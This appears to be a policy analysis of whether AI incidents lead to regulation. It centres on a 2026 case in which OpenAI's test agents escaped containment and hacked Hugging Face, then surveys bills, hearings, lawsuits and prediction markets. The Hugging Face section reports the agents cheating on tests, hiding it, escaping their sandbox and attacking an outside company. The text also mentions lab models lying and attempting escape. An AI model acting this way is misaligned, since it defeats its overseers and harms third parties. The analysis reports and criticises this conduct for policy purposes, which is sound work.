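An AI incident short of catastrophe probably would not bring oversight by itself. An alarming incident can bring attention within days and promises within weeks, but one incident rarely leads to enough votes for a binding law. The best test so far is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Ten weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for it, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. By early December, more than four months after OpenAI's announcement, Congress had not passed a binding law. Most safety laws that followed past disasters took longer than that, so the breach may yet contribute to one.

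### The warning-shot hypothesis

The warning-shot hypothesis is the claim that an AI incident short of catastrophe will bring effective oversight in time to prevent something worse. Some AI security experts had long thought that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

There is a good political case that an incident would bring oversight. Legislators find it hard to justify a definite cost today to prevent a harm that may never happen. After an incident, they can say they are responding to something real, and a worried senator knows that colleagues and voters have seen the same thing. Some AI executives have also said that evidence would persuade them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that much stronger action may eventually be justified, but only if there is clearer evidence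 of imminent danger and enough detail to write sensible rules. An incident could provide both the evidence and the detail.

For technical reasons, a clumsy, partial failure that serves as a warning also looks more likely than it once did. Early writing on AI risk often assumed that a dangerous system would behave well until it was powerful enough to win, with no small failure beforehand. But today's models have uneven abilities, and one can be an expert hacker while judging poorly whether it will get caught. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a model with aims of its own might act early because its successor may not share them.

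A more modest version of the hypothesis is that a series of events would bring oversight even if no single event did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face breach might not prompt regulation on its own. But it came only months after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed American officials, and he thought the accumulating evidence made the trend clear. This fits Birkland's finding that governments learn from a series of events. This version of the hypothesis is harder to test, because if oversight has not come, its supporters can always say that more events are needed.

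### Why a warning might fail

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development would welcome regulation but reject the idea that an incident would bring it. They argue that people learn from an event only if they already have a way to interpret it, and that others will be confused, blame the wrong thing, or get used to it.

One of their examples is an AI system that runs intensive care equipment and lets thousands of patients die because it has calculated that this will reduce cost and suffering. News of the deaths would come out one hospital at a time, and one might blame a power cut while another blamed a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on a different explanation or lost interest. The AI industry might dispute the findings, and the next such event would seem less shocking.

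This applies to experts too. Many AI safety researchers used to say that evidence of a model deceiving its trainers would be an obvious reason to stop. When an experiment at Anthropic produced something like it, they argued about whether it was the behaviour they had feared.

People who doubt the largest risks may barely change their minds even after a disaster. In a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and others, sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.10%. They expected to raise it only to 0.25% after a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. They could still support oversight after such incidents, since someone can demand a regulator after 100,000 deaths without believing that AI will kill everybody.

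Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, doubt that a clear warning will come. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a halt to frontier AI development. They think a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop, so any AI disaster that humanity survives will probably come from a weaker system.

People may learn the wrong lesson from an incident and treat it as a reason to build more powerful AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was misuse and that they had to hurry to build AI that could defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had first tricked a model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have detected the trick.

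Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to warning signs. They recall that around 2010 some people argued the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By 2025 AI systems had done both in laboratory tests, and most people paid little attention. Each later attempt might be slightly more competent, but it would no longer be news.

Engineers may not learn what to fix even from a warning that everybody recognises. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA was able to work out the probable causes and change the spacecraft because its engineers understood every component. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI company cannot do this, since training produces a model whose inner workings nobody designed. The company can only retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

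Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger case that people would learn the wrong lessons from a disaster than that people would be indifferent to it. In August 2025 it was fair to say that society had ignored the warning signs, but Congress did not ignore the Hugging Face breach. Their argument is also specifically about superintelligence. Legislators who learned only about misuse from a disaster could still require audits and incident reports and create a power to stop models. Those measures would count as independent oversight even if Yudkowsky and Soares thought them inadequate.

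### Eight conditions for an effective warning

Researchers who doubt that people should wait for a warning have set out eight conditions for one to work:

- The event has to be likely to happen at all.
- It has to come early enough for a response to help.
- People have to feel its effects, or at least find it vivid.
- It has to happen suddenly, because people adjust to gradual change.
- It has to surprise them enough to change their beliefs.
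- They have to attribute it to AI.
- It has to turn them against unrestrained AI development.
- Somebody has to have a workable response ready.

Few imaginable incidents meet all eight conditions. An AI-assisted pandemic would be terrifying, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped, just as they still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Footage of armed robots in Ukraine is frightening, but the robots have arrived gradually, and an army that is losing soldiers will want more of them. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to connect to AI, but the obvious response would be to buy AI for defence.

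A cyberattack that did not involve AI shows what can happen when most of the conditions hold. In May 2021 criminals held Colonial Pipeline's computer systems to ransom, and the company stopped pumping fuel to the southeastern United States. Drivers queued for petrol and stations ran dry. About three weeks later the Transportation Security Administration, which had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline security, made reporting such attacks compulsory. Ten months after the attack, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents.

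The Colonial Pipeline attack is an encouraging precedent because it killed nobody and still led to binding rules. But the Transportation Security Administration could issue those rules within weeks because it already had legal power over pipelines. No federal agency has comparable power over AI developers, so an AI incident would have to lead Congress to create a regulator before anyone could write the rules.

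### How preparation could help

People who take the objections seriously often conclude that society should prepare for ambiguous incidents. Supporters of oversight can draft bills, arrange for independent investigators, and agree in advance which events should lead to action. Agreeing early helps because once an incident has happened, everybody will have reasons to interpret it in the way that suits them. If senators from both parties had agreed in January 2026 that compulsory audits would be justified if AI agents broke into another company without being told to, a senator who wanted to wait after the July breach would have had to explain what had changed.

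Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this reply. They point out that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and used the attacks as a reason to do it. Politicians who were prepared could likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban work on superintelligence. But Iraq's government had little to do with the attacks, so the example also shows that preparation can be dangerous, because a group with a finished plan may push it through whether or not it addresses what went wrong.

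### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, later told senators that the company had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Painter said the agents found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He called the break-in an offshoot of a "much more ambitious goal".

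Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without naming OpenAI's models as the cause. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

The table scores the breach on the eight conditions.

| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | It happened |
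| Early enough | Probably met | It did limited harm, and companies could still change how they test and train models |
| Vivid | Partly met | The story was memorable, but nobody was hurt and few people used Hugging Face |
| Sudden | Met | The public learned the main facts within a week |
| Surprising | Met for most legislators | Specialists had seen similar behaviour before |
| Attributed to AI | Mostly met | OpenAI blamed its own models, though some experts blamed its precautions |
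| Turned people against unrestrained development | Partly met | It led to calls for regulation, but also for more open models and better cyber defence |
| Response ready | Met, but without agreement | Several bills already existed in draft |

This is a good score for an event that killed nobody. Attribution is usually the hardest condition to meet, but here the developer resolved most of it by confessing. The weakest scores are for vividness and for turning people against unrestrained development. Most Americans would not have noticed the Hugging Face breach without reading about it, whereas drivers notice when they cannot buy petrol.

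People also drew conflicting lessons from it. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected that OpenAI had failed to build a secure test environment. That may explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company. Companies need better isolation if the main problem was security, but if it was the agents' behaviour, isolation will help only for a while, because later models will be better at escaping.

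The sceptics are right that people can draw different lessons from the same event. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, wanted fewer restrictions on some models. His company had used a Chinese open model to analyse the attack because American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded that the United States needs competitive open models of its own. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models, and said they would then have to do more to defend the organisations that lost access to them. All three arguments are reasonable, but only Trager's leads naturally to a larger role for government.

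These disagreements had little immediate effect in Washington. According to Lawfare, officials cared less about how or why the breach had happened than about using it to revive AI legislation. A prepared response is supposed to work this way, but the legislation may not address the actual problem.

### Why this incident got attention

Earlier incidents had done at least as much damage and received far less attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) describes a Chinese state hacking group that used Anthropic's Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. Anthropic revealed this in November 2025, and the largest response in Washington was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies. Few American policymakers seemed to notice, although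 the attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims.

The essay offers two explanations for the different reaction in July. One is that agents that escape and attack on their own make a better story because they resemble science fiction. The other is that an authoritative source told people the event was important. OpenAI announced it publicly, whereas Anthropic had described an earlier escape by Mythos deep in a 244-page technical document, and small cybersecurity firms supplied most of the details about Mexico.

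If the second explanation is right, AI companies have a good deal of influence over which incidents become warnings, because they choose whether to publish them and how prominently. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried at the September hearing that policymakers did not know how many such incidents had happened, because many may never become public. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by IAPS, a Washington think tank, points out that no federal rule requires companies to report on their internal models or on incidents involving them. Hugging Face had its own reason to disclose the July breach, but an escape that harmed no outsider might have stayed secret.

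So the warning-shot hypothesis partly depends on oversight that does not yet exist. To learn from small AI failures, a country needs a duty to report them and an independent investigator. After the July breach, METR urged companies to record such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated part of the breach with OpenAI's consent. They learned a good deal about how the agents had reasoned and cooperated, which suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic about analysing such failures. But Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, called the outside investigation incomplete and limited in scope.

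### What followed, and what had already begun

Federal and state governments had been working on AI rules for months before Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, so a simple timeline would overstate the breach's influence. The table marks which efforts were already under way by then.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Under way before the disclosure? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
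| 2 June | Trump orders voluntary testing of models' cyber abilities | Yes | In force but voluntary |
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan release the draft Great American AI Act | Yes | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| 6 July | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Yes | Binding; audits start in 2028 |
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Yes; the text bears the date 13 July | Not passed |
| 23 July | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Yes; it grew out of the June draft | Not passed; under revision |
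| 31 July to 3 August | House members and 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI | No | Demands for information and records |
| 10 September | Two senators demand information from OpenAI | No | Hawley's inquiry led to a hearing |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the accord | Partly; officials were considering industry self-regulation | Voluntary |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue AI agents | No | No law |
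| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | No | In court |
| 19 November to 3 December | Members of Congress publish the FRONTIER revision, the SAFE AI draft and the MONITOR Act | Partly | Not passed |

The only new binding law in the table is the one Illinois enacted ten days before the disclosure. The breach probably had little effect on the July text of the FRONTIER Act either, because its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement, which is too little time to write a bill of that length. The breach may have improved the bill's reception.

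The AI Kill Switch Act shows that a bill can be finished before the public learns of an incident used to justify it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presented the bill on 23 July as an answer to the problems behind the Hugging Face breach and the government's earlier shutdown of two Anthropic models. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

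The bill would cover AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company running them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have to keep a working way to shut these systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown and send inspectors to check that the company had obeyed. A company that ignored the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

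However, the bill might not have applied to the breach, even though its sponsor offered it as a response. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the whole episode grew out of structured testing, while the government could argue that the test ended once the agents reached somebody else's computers.

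The bill would also fall short of independent oversight, because nobody outside the company would routinely examine models before something went wrong. It is strong on the power to stop a model, and its first rules would be due within 90 days of enactment, far sooner than the main duties in the SAFE AI draft. On 6 August Rep. Ted Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill that year (Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but it had not done so by early December.

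### Letters, hearings and lawsuits

The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). On 31 July, members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing and complain that it had apparently failed to detect and stop the agents in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). The same day, Public Citizen's open letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called for a congressional investigation and for Congress to consider independent oversight. On 3 August, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and accused it of acting without "reasonable controls or oversight".

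Republican officials were as quick to object as Democrats. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation through a subcommittee that deals with disasters. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its handling of the test "reckless". Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, as ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

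OpenAI cooperated selectively. It published a long account of the breach, but Hawley complained that the company had redacted important details. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked for the agents' logs but did not get them. In a follow-up letter, his office called the company's reply "insufficient". Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the Senate hearing.

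At the hearing on 30 September, senators from both parties were alarmed but did not agree on a remedy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, told them, "These are our warning shots." He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Hawley was more interested in liability, and asked why AI companies should not have to pay for the damage their systems cause. Republican Joni Ernst warned that China would not pause if the United States did. Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

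Liability could constrain AI companies sooner than a new regulator could, because courts can apply existing laws. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not seek money. OpenAI said the suit was "completely without merit". California filed its own lawsuit on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

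A court order or settlement could put OpenAI under outside supervision without any action by Congress. That would be progress on binding law, but it would not cover OpenAI's competitors. Criminal cases may also be hard to prove. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that criminal statutes usually require proof of what a person intended, which is difficult when software chose the target. He expected confusing case law and thought a new statute would be better.

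Companies changed their behaviour before the law changed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of one of its models and Anthropic paused some of its training. The accord then combined scattered promises into a common set, which was still voluntary.

### Other causes of the autumn shift

The breach was only one of several things that made AI regulation more popular in the autumn. The main alternative explanation is a series of resignations and warnings from inside the AI companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to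 Digital Market Reports.

The breach gave Hawley something specific to investigate, and AI researchers' warnings made it urgent. His investigation began two days after Coxon's announcement and seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. His letter mentioned three Anthropic researchers who had said publicly that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reported that he acted in response to such concerns, and that the backlash against frontier AI had reached a new high that week. Hawley said he was also responding to OpenAI's report on the breach, published about two weeks earlier.

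Polling suggests that the events of September raised public concern about AI more than the July breach did. The share of Americans who placed AI among their top five priorities rose much more between August and October than in the previous eight months. If the breach had been the main cause, the share would probably have risen more by August. The breach may have had a delayed effect, though, because the most disturbing details came out only at the end of August.

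The resignations and the breach also strengthened each other. A researcher's warning of human extinction is harder to dismiss once an AI has attacked someone on its own, and so is an accident at one company when its own employees are resigning. People had heard about both events, so neither should get all the credit for what followed.

Mythos probably influenced Congress and the administration more than either event did. It brought Trahan into the work on a federal bill, and the voluntary testing order and temporary export controls on Anthropic's models followed in June. Mythos alarmed officials mainly because of what it could do, before it had caused a disaster. This complicates the simple version of the hypothesis, because it suggests that a convincing demonstration can prompt officials to do at least as much as a real incident would.

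The change of majority in the November election has improved a bill's prospects in the House more than the breach did. The election also helps explain why Trahan and Schiff published stronger bills in November and December, although the breach gave them a better argument for doing so.

The breach's clearest contribution was to the content of the debate, because it explains why senators began asking how a company supervises its agents. Older worries about jobs and data centres make politicians more willing to act against AI companies, but they do not explain that line of questioning.

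### How much difference an incident makes

Growing public concern since December 2025 has added about eight percentage points to the chance of a binding federal law by the end of 2028, which is now about 23%. If the breach caused a quarter to a half of that increase, it added two to four points. This is a guess, but a much larger effect would be hard to reconcile with how much had started before July and how much did not happen until September.

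It is too early to say that the breach won't lead to oversight, since some of the laws that followed past disasters took well over a year. The Brennan Center for Justice's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urged Congress to examine systemic failures with regulation in view, and Democratic committee chairs can do that from January. If they have not advanced a bill by the summer of 2027, the breach will probably lead to little more than hearings, as many earlier incidents did.

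A second breach without casualties might have less effect than the first, because legislators would be less surprised. But suppose that in early 2027 an AI agent acting on its own disabled several hospitals and caused ten deaths, well below California's catastrophe threshold. If investigators quickly established the cause, the chance of a binding bill passing the House might rise from 80% to 90%, the chance of the Senate agreeing from 45% to 65%, and the chance of the result becoming law from 65% to 75%. The overall chance of a binding law would then be about 44%, nearly double the present estimate.

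Even then, full oversight would probably not be in place by the end of 2028, because the law's main duties would not begin right away. The chance of an arrangement that meets all five tests by that date might rise from about 5% to 10%. Congress could improve on this by giving an existing agency emergency powers immediately, as the Kill Switch and SAFE AI proposals would do in different ways.

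## What do prediction markets and forecasting panels say about AI legislation?

In June and July 2026, forecasters put the chance of new federal AI rules by the end of the year at between 9% and 21%, depending on which rules counted. These forecasts are an outside check on estimates such as the 23% chance of a binding frontier AI law by the end of 2028. The check is weak because few people trade on the questions and most of the questions close before the new Congress can act. None of the questions is directly about independent oversight. The closest is about a formal government veto over frontier models before 2028, which forecasters gave a 10% chance in August 2025.

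### How a price becomes a probability

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Kalshi, an American exchange, sells one that pays $1 if a qualifying AI bill becomes law, under the terms in its *AILEGISLATION*. Suppose the contract costs 28 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 35% expects an average payout of 35 cents, so buying looks profitable. A trader who believes the chance is 20% will instead pay 72 cents for a "No" contract. The price moves until the two sides balance, and people then read a price of 28 cents as a 28% chance.

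This reading is only approximate. A price weights opinions by the money behind them, so one confident trader with $10,000 can outweigh a hundred people with $10 each. That makes the price more accurate if the rich trader knows more than the others, and less accurate otherwise. Fees and the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers also make the figure imprecise by a few percentage points.

Polymarket works like Kalshi, with real money. Manifold uses play money, so careless bettors risk only their reputation. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading. The site combines these into one figure and scores each user once the answer is known. The research organisation RAND runs a similar site.

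### The forecasts in 2026

Prediction market prices on a federal AI law fell in the first half of the year. Kalshi's contract fell from 32 cents in March (Solflare, *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*) to 17 cents on 3 June (ClearMarket, *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*). Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* fell from 28% in May to 9% by 3 June (ClearMarket, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*).

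Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* attracted many more forecasters, 820 by late July. It is part of a yearly contest for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Only forecasts in place on 17 January count towards the $10,000 in prizes, according to the blog's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. Contestants can update their forecasts later but have less reason to, so some of the 820 may not have looked at the question since winter.

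The table lists the main questions that were still open in 2026.

| Platform | What would settle it as Yes | Deadline | Size | Probability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | A law restricting the creation, training, certain uses or foreign trade of products built on large language models | 1 January 2027 | $7,100 traded by June | 32% in March 2026, 17% in June |
| Polymarket | A law banning specific AI systems, limiting their training or uses, or requiring human oversight of them | 31 December 2026 | $99,000 traded by June | 28% in May 2026, 9% in June |
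| Metaculus | A law or executive order imposing a safety requirement because of a model's general capability | 31 December 2026 | 820 forecasters | 21% in July 2026 |
| Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question | The same | 31 December 2026 | 3 traders in January, 34 in May | 37% in January 2026, 26% in May |
| Manifold, vetting of models like Mythos | A law or final agency rule requiring vetting or a licence | End of 2026 | 7 traders | 35% in June 2026 |
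| Manifold, preemption | A law that expressly overrides some state AI rules | 3 January 2027 | 13 traders | 38% in November 2025, 24% in March 2026 |
| Metaculus, veto | Formal US government power to veto the deployment of frontier AI | End of 2027 | 72 forecasters | 10% in August 2025 |
| Manifold, licences | A US policy requiring a licence to develop frontier models | "By 2028" | 22 traders | 39% in September 2024, 49% in February 2026, 44% in April |
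| Metaculus, safety checks | A federal law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models | 20 January 2029 | 108 forecasters | 35% in August 2025, 25% in November |

In early May the White House said it was studying an order that would require new models to be proven safe before release. The price of Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* jumped about 12 points, to 31%. An automated account switched its bets from No to Yes on the grounds that such an order would qualify. Trump's June order made the testing voluntary, and Metaculus later listed a "watered down" order among the reasons for a lower forecast.

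The same account also cited progress on a Senate bill about chatbot disclosures and age checks as a reason for its bet, but the question excludes rules aimed at a particular audience. In a market with 34 traders, a few people or programs that misread the criteria can move the price.

### What would settle each question

An event that settles one of the three biggest questions might not affect the other two, even though the questions sound alike. The table applies each question's criteria to five hypothetical events.

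| Event before the deadline | Kalshi | Polymarket | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress bans chatbots from one use, such as giving legal advice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Congress requires frontier developers to undergo audits and report incidents, with no power to stop a model | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Congress requires official approval before a frontier model's release | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
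| Congress bars the sale of American language models to one named country | Yes | Probably not | Possibly |
| The president orders frontier developers to run safety tests | No | No | Yes |

Kalshi's market could therefore resolve yes on a law unrelated to catastrophic risk, and resolve no even if Congress passed a national version of the Illinois audits. The first possibility makes the price overstate the chance of a frontier law and the second makes it understate that chance, so simply marking the price down would not give a reliable estimate. Narrow laws probably have the larger effect. On Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, which runs to 3 January 2027, traders at one point gave 43% to limits on deepfakes of real people and 13% to limits on models above a certain size.

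Kalshi left its 2025 contract open after Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, because the act covers publishing intimate images, including ones made with AI, and does not regulate language models. Under the listing at Robinhood, a broker that resells the contract, *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, a ban on creating the images with language models would have counted. The outcome could therefore depend on whether a bill banned making the images or only publishing them, a distinction that matters little to anyone worried about frontier AI.

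The Metaculus question also had a borderline case, the White House task force's October directive on disclosing incidents. Mandatory incident reporting is one of the question's listed safety requirements, but the directive was neither a law nor an executive order, so it probably does not count.

Preemption questions also need careful reading. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* would resolve Yes if Congress passed either a law that penalises states for enforcing their AI rules or one that replaces state rules with federal ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have qualified if enacted. A trader could buy Yes hoping for strong federal audits or fearing that Congress would wipe out state laws, so the price doesn't show whether oversight is getting closer.

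### Thin trading

Traders correct a wrong price only if they can make enough money by doing so. On 3 June, ClearMarket recorded $31 of trading in Kalshi's AI contract over 24 hours, and about $7,100 since the contract opened. Kalshi lets each member hold a position of up to $25,000, more than three times the total traded in the AI contract. People had traded over $1.4 billion on Kalshi's midterm markets by election day (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Kalshi’s midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*). A political analyst who spots an error in the AI contract's price therefore has more incentive to work on a Senate race instead.

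Polymarket's AI contract is larger but still small. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* counted 597 traders and 1,678 transactions worth about $96,000, an average of $57 per transaction. Polymarket describes this as "strong engagement". Orrery's *The market moved* reports that in May the price fell seven points in a day, to 23%, on trades worth $151.51. A drop on so little trading could reflect new information about Congress, or only one trader's need for cash.

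Markets with very few traders can produce logically inconsistent forecasts. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* is about a law that could prevent a company from training or deploying a model. In a snapshot from before 2026, its four traders gave 69% to such a law being in force before 2029 and 66% to one before 2030. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030. Anyone could have made a certain profit by betting against the first and on the second, but nobody had done so.

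### Long waits

A distant deadline can keep the price of a Yes contract on an unlikely event too high. Suppose all traders agree that a law has a 2% chance of passing within two years, and banks pay 4% annual interest. A No contract has a 98% chance of paying $1, but a dollar in two years is worth only about 92 cents today, so nobody will pay more than about 91 cents for the contract. Since the Yes and No prices add up to a dollar, Yes can stay at about 9 cents even though every trader thinks the chance is only 2%.

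An exchange can reduce this distortion by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. Manifold uses play money, but a trader who locks it up until 2028 still cannot use it on questions that settle next month. The distortion is largest when the probability is small and the wait is long, as with most questions about frontier AI law.

Forecasts also become outdated as a deadline approaches, even if nothing happens, because less time remains for a law to pass. Kalshi's 17% on 3 June covered 212 days. Spread evenly, that is a chance of about 0.09% a day, which leaves roughly 2% for the 27 days after 5 December. By the same calculation, Polymarket's 9% falls to about 1%, and Metaculus's 21% in late July to about 4%. Congress does not legislate at an even rate, and it often attaches other measures to the defence bill in December, so a narrow rule that would satisfy Kalshi may be somewhat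 more likely than these estimates, but a comprehensive frontier law is not.

### Do any of the questions meet the five tests?

Three of the questions are about the power to stop a model, but none covers who does the checking or what access they get. None requires a law to pass all five tests of independent oversight.

Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) is the best of these. The word "formal" should exclude the administration's current informal influence over releases. The forecast is 10% by the end of 2027. That is easily compatible with the estimate of a 16% chance that Congress passes a law with stopping power by the end of 2028, which covers an extra year. However, 72 people made the forecast before Mythos, the Hugging Face breach and the midterms, when few politicians were discussing a veto. A new forecast would probably be higher.

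Manifold's traders were far more optimistic about licensing, with *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* at 44% in April 2026. Requiring a company to have a licence before it develops a model is a kind of veto, so it is difficult to believe both 44% and 10%. The dates may explain some of the gap, because "by 2028" could mean the beginning or the end of that year. The licence question also accepts any "policy", which might include an executive order. Even so, the lower figure is more plausible. It comes from more people, and mandatory licensing would require Trump to reverse his public refusal to authorise it, or Congress to act faster than it has on almost any technology.

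The wording of Manifold's question about a national law comes closest to the tests. The law must be in force, not merely enacted, and must require an evaluation or licence that a model could fail. But the question would also count an executive order that survives the first 100 days of a president from the other party, and evaluations that developers run on their own models. The market has only four traders, so its price is weak evidence.

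Other Manifold forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Early in 2026, Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* included a list in which traders gave 82% to testing and evaluation requirements for frontier models by 2028, but 16% to a regulatory body modelled on the Food and Drug Administration by the end of 2027. Some of the difference is reasonable, since Congress could require tests without creating an agency. But Metaculus gave only 25% to mandatory safety checks by January 2029, and the two sites' forecasts can hardly both be right unless Manifold's traders expected much weaker requirements to count.

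A question that matched the tests would have to spell out each part. For example, will a federal law in force on 31 December 2028 require a body that frontier developers cannot dismiss to examine their most capable models, and let an official delay or stop a model that fails? Forecasters might split this into two questions, on enactment and on entry into force, because with a delay like the 18 months in the SAFE AI draft, a law could be enacted by that date but not yet be in force.

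### Beyond the end of this Congress

The markets on a 2026 law provide little evidence about what the new Democratic majorities will do. The Kalshi, Polymarket and Metaculus questions close before those majorities take over, and Manifold's preemption question closes on the day the new Congress begins. All of them seem likely to resolve No, which would be evidence about the old Congress.

If the daily chance of a qualifying law stayed at the level implied by Polymarket's price in June, the probability of one between 5 December 2026 and the end of 2028 would be about 29%. Kalshi's price on the same day implies about 49%. The first figure is close to the 23% estimate for a binding frontier law, and the second is more than twice that estimate. Both markets count narrow laws, which should make their figures too high for this purpose, while the Democratic victory should make them too low. Because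 two similar contracts give such different results, the Polymarket figure is only weak support for the 23% estimate.

The Metaculus question on safety checks has a more suitable time frame, because it runs to the last day of Trump's term. The forecast stood at 35% in August 2025, when it appeared in Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), and at 25% that November, according to a list in Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024* (2025). The question counts regulations and executive orders as well as laws, so the probability of a law alone should be lower. But forecasters gave the 25% before AI became a prominent issue, so the probability may have risen since. It is hard to say which effect is bigger. The forecast mildly supports an estimate of about one in four and does not support one above a half.

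Expert panels look further ahead. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in past forecasting tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

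The panel's question is much broader than American legislation. Action by any of three governments would count, whether through a statute or an emergency order. Some panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to the European Commission's new powers over general-purpose models. Others thought Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos proved that dangerous capabilities already existed. Those who expected a later date argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether its maker may publish it.

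The June export controls on Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed. They did not settle the question, because Anthropic had already released the models. That timing fits the second group's view that governments step in after release. But the controls also showed that a government hostile to regulation would restrict a frontier model on short notice, which many panellists might have thought unlikely a week earlier. Panellists would probably give earlier dates if the survey were repeated.

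The question could resolve Yes without independent oversight, because a president could block one release under an old law, with no outside examination of the model and no duty to examine the next one. The panel's forecast is therefore better evidence that governments will sometimes block models than that they will create an institution to inspect them.

### How accurate are these forecasts?

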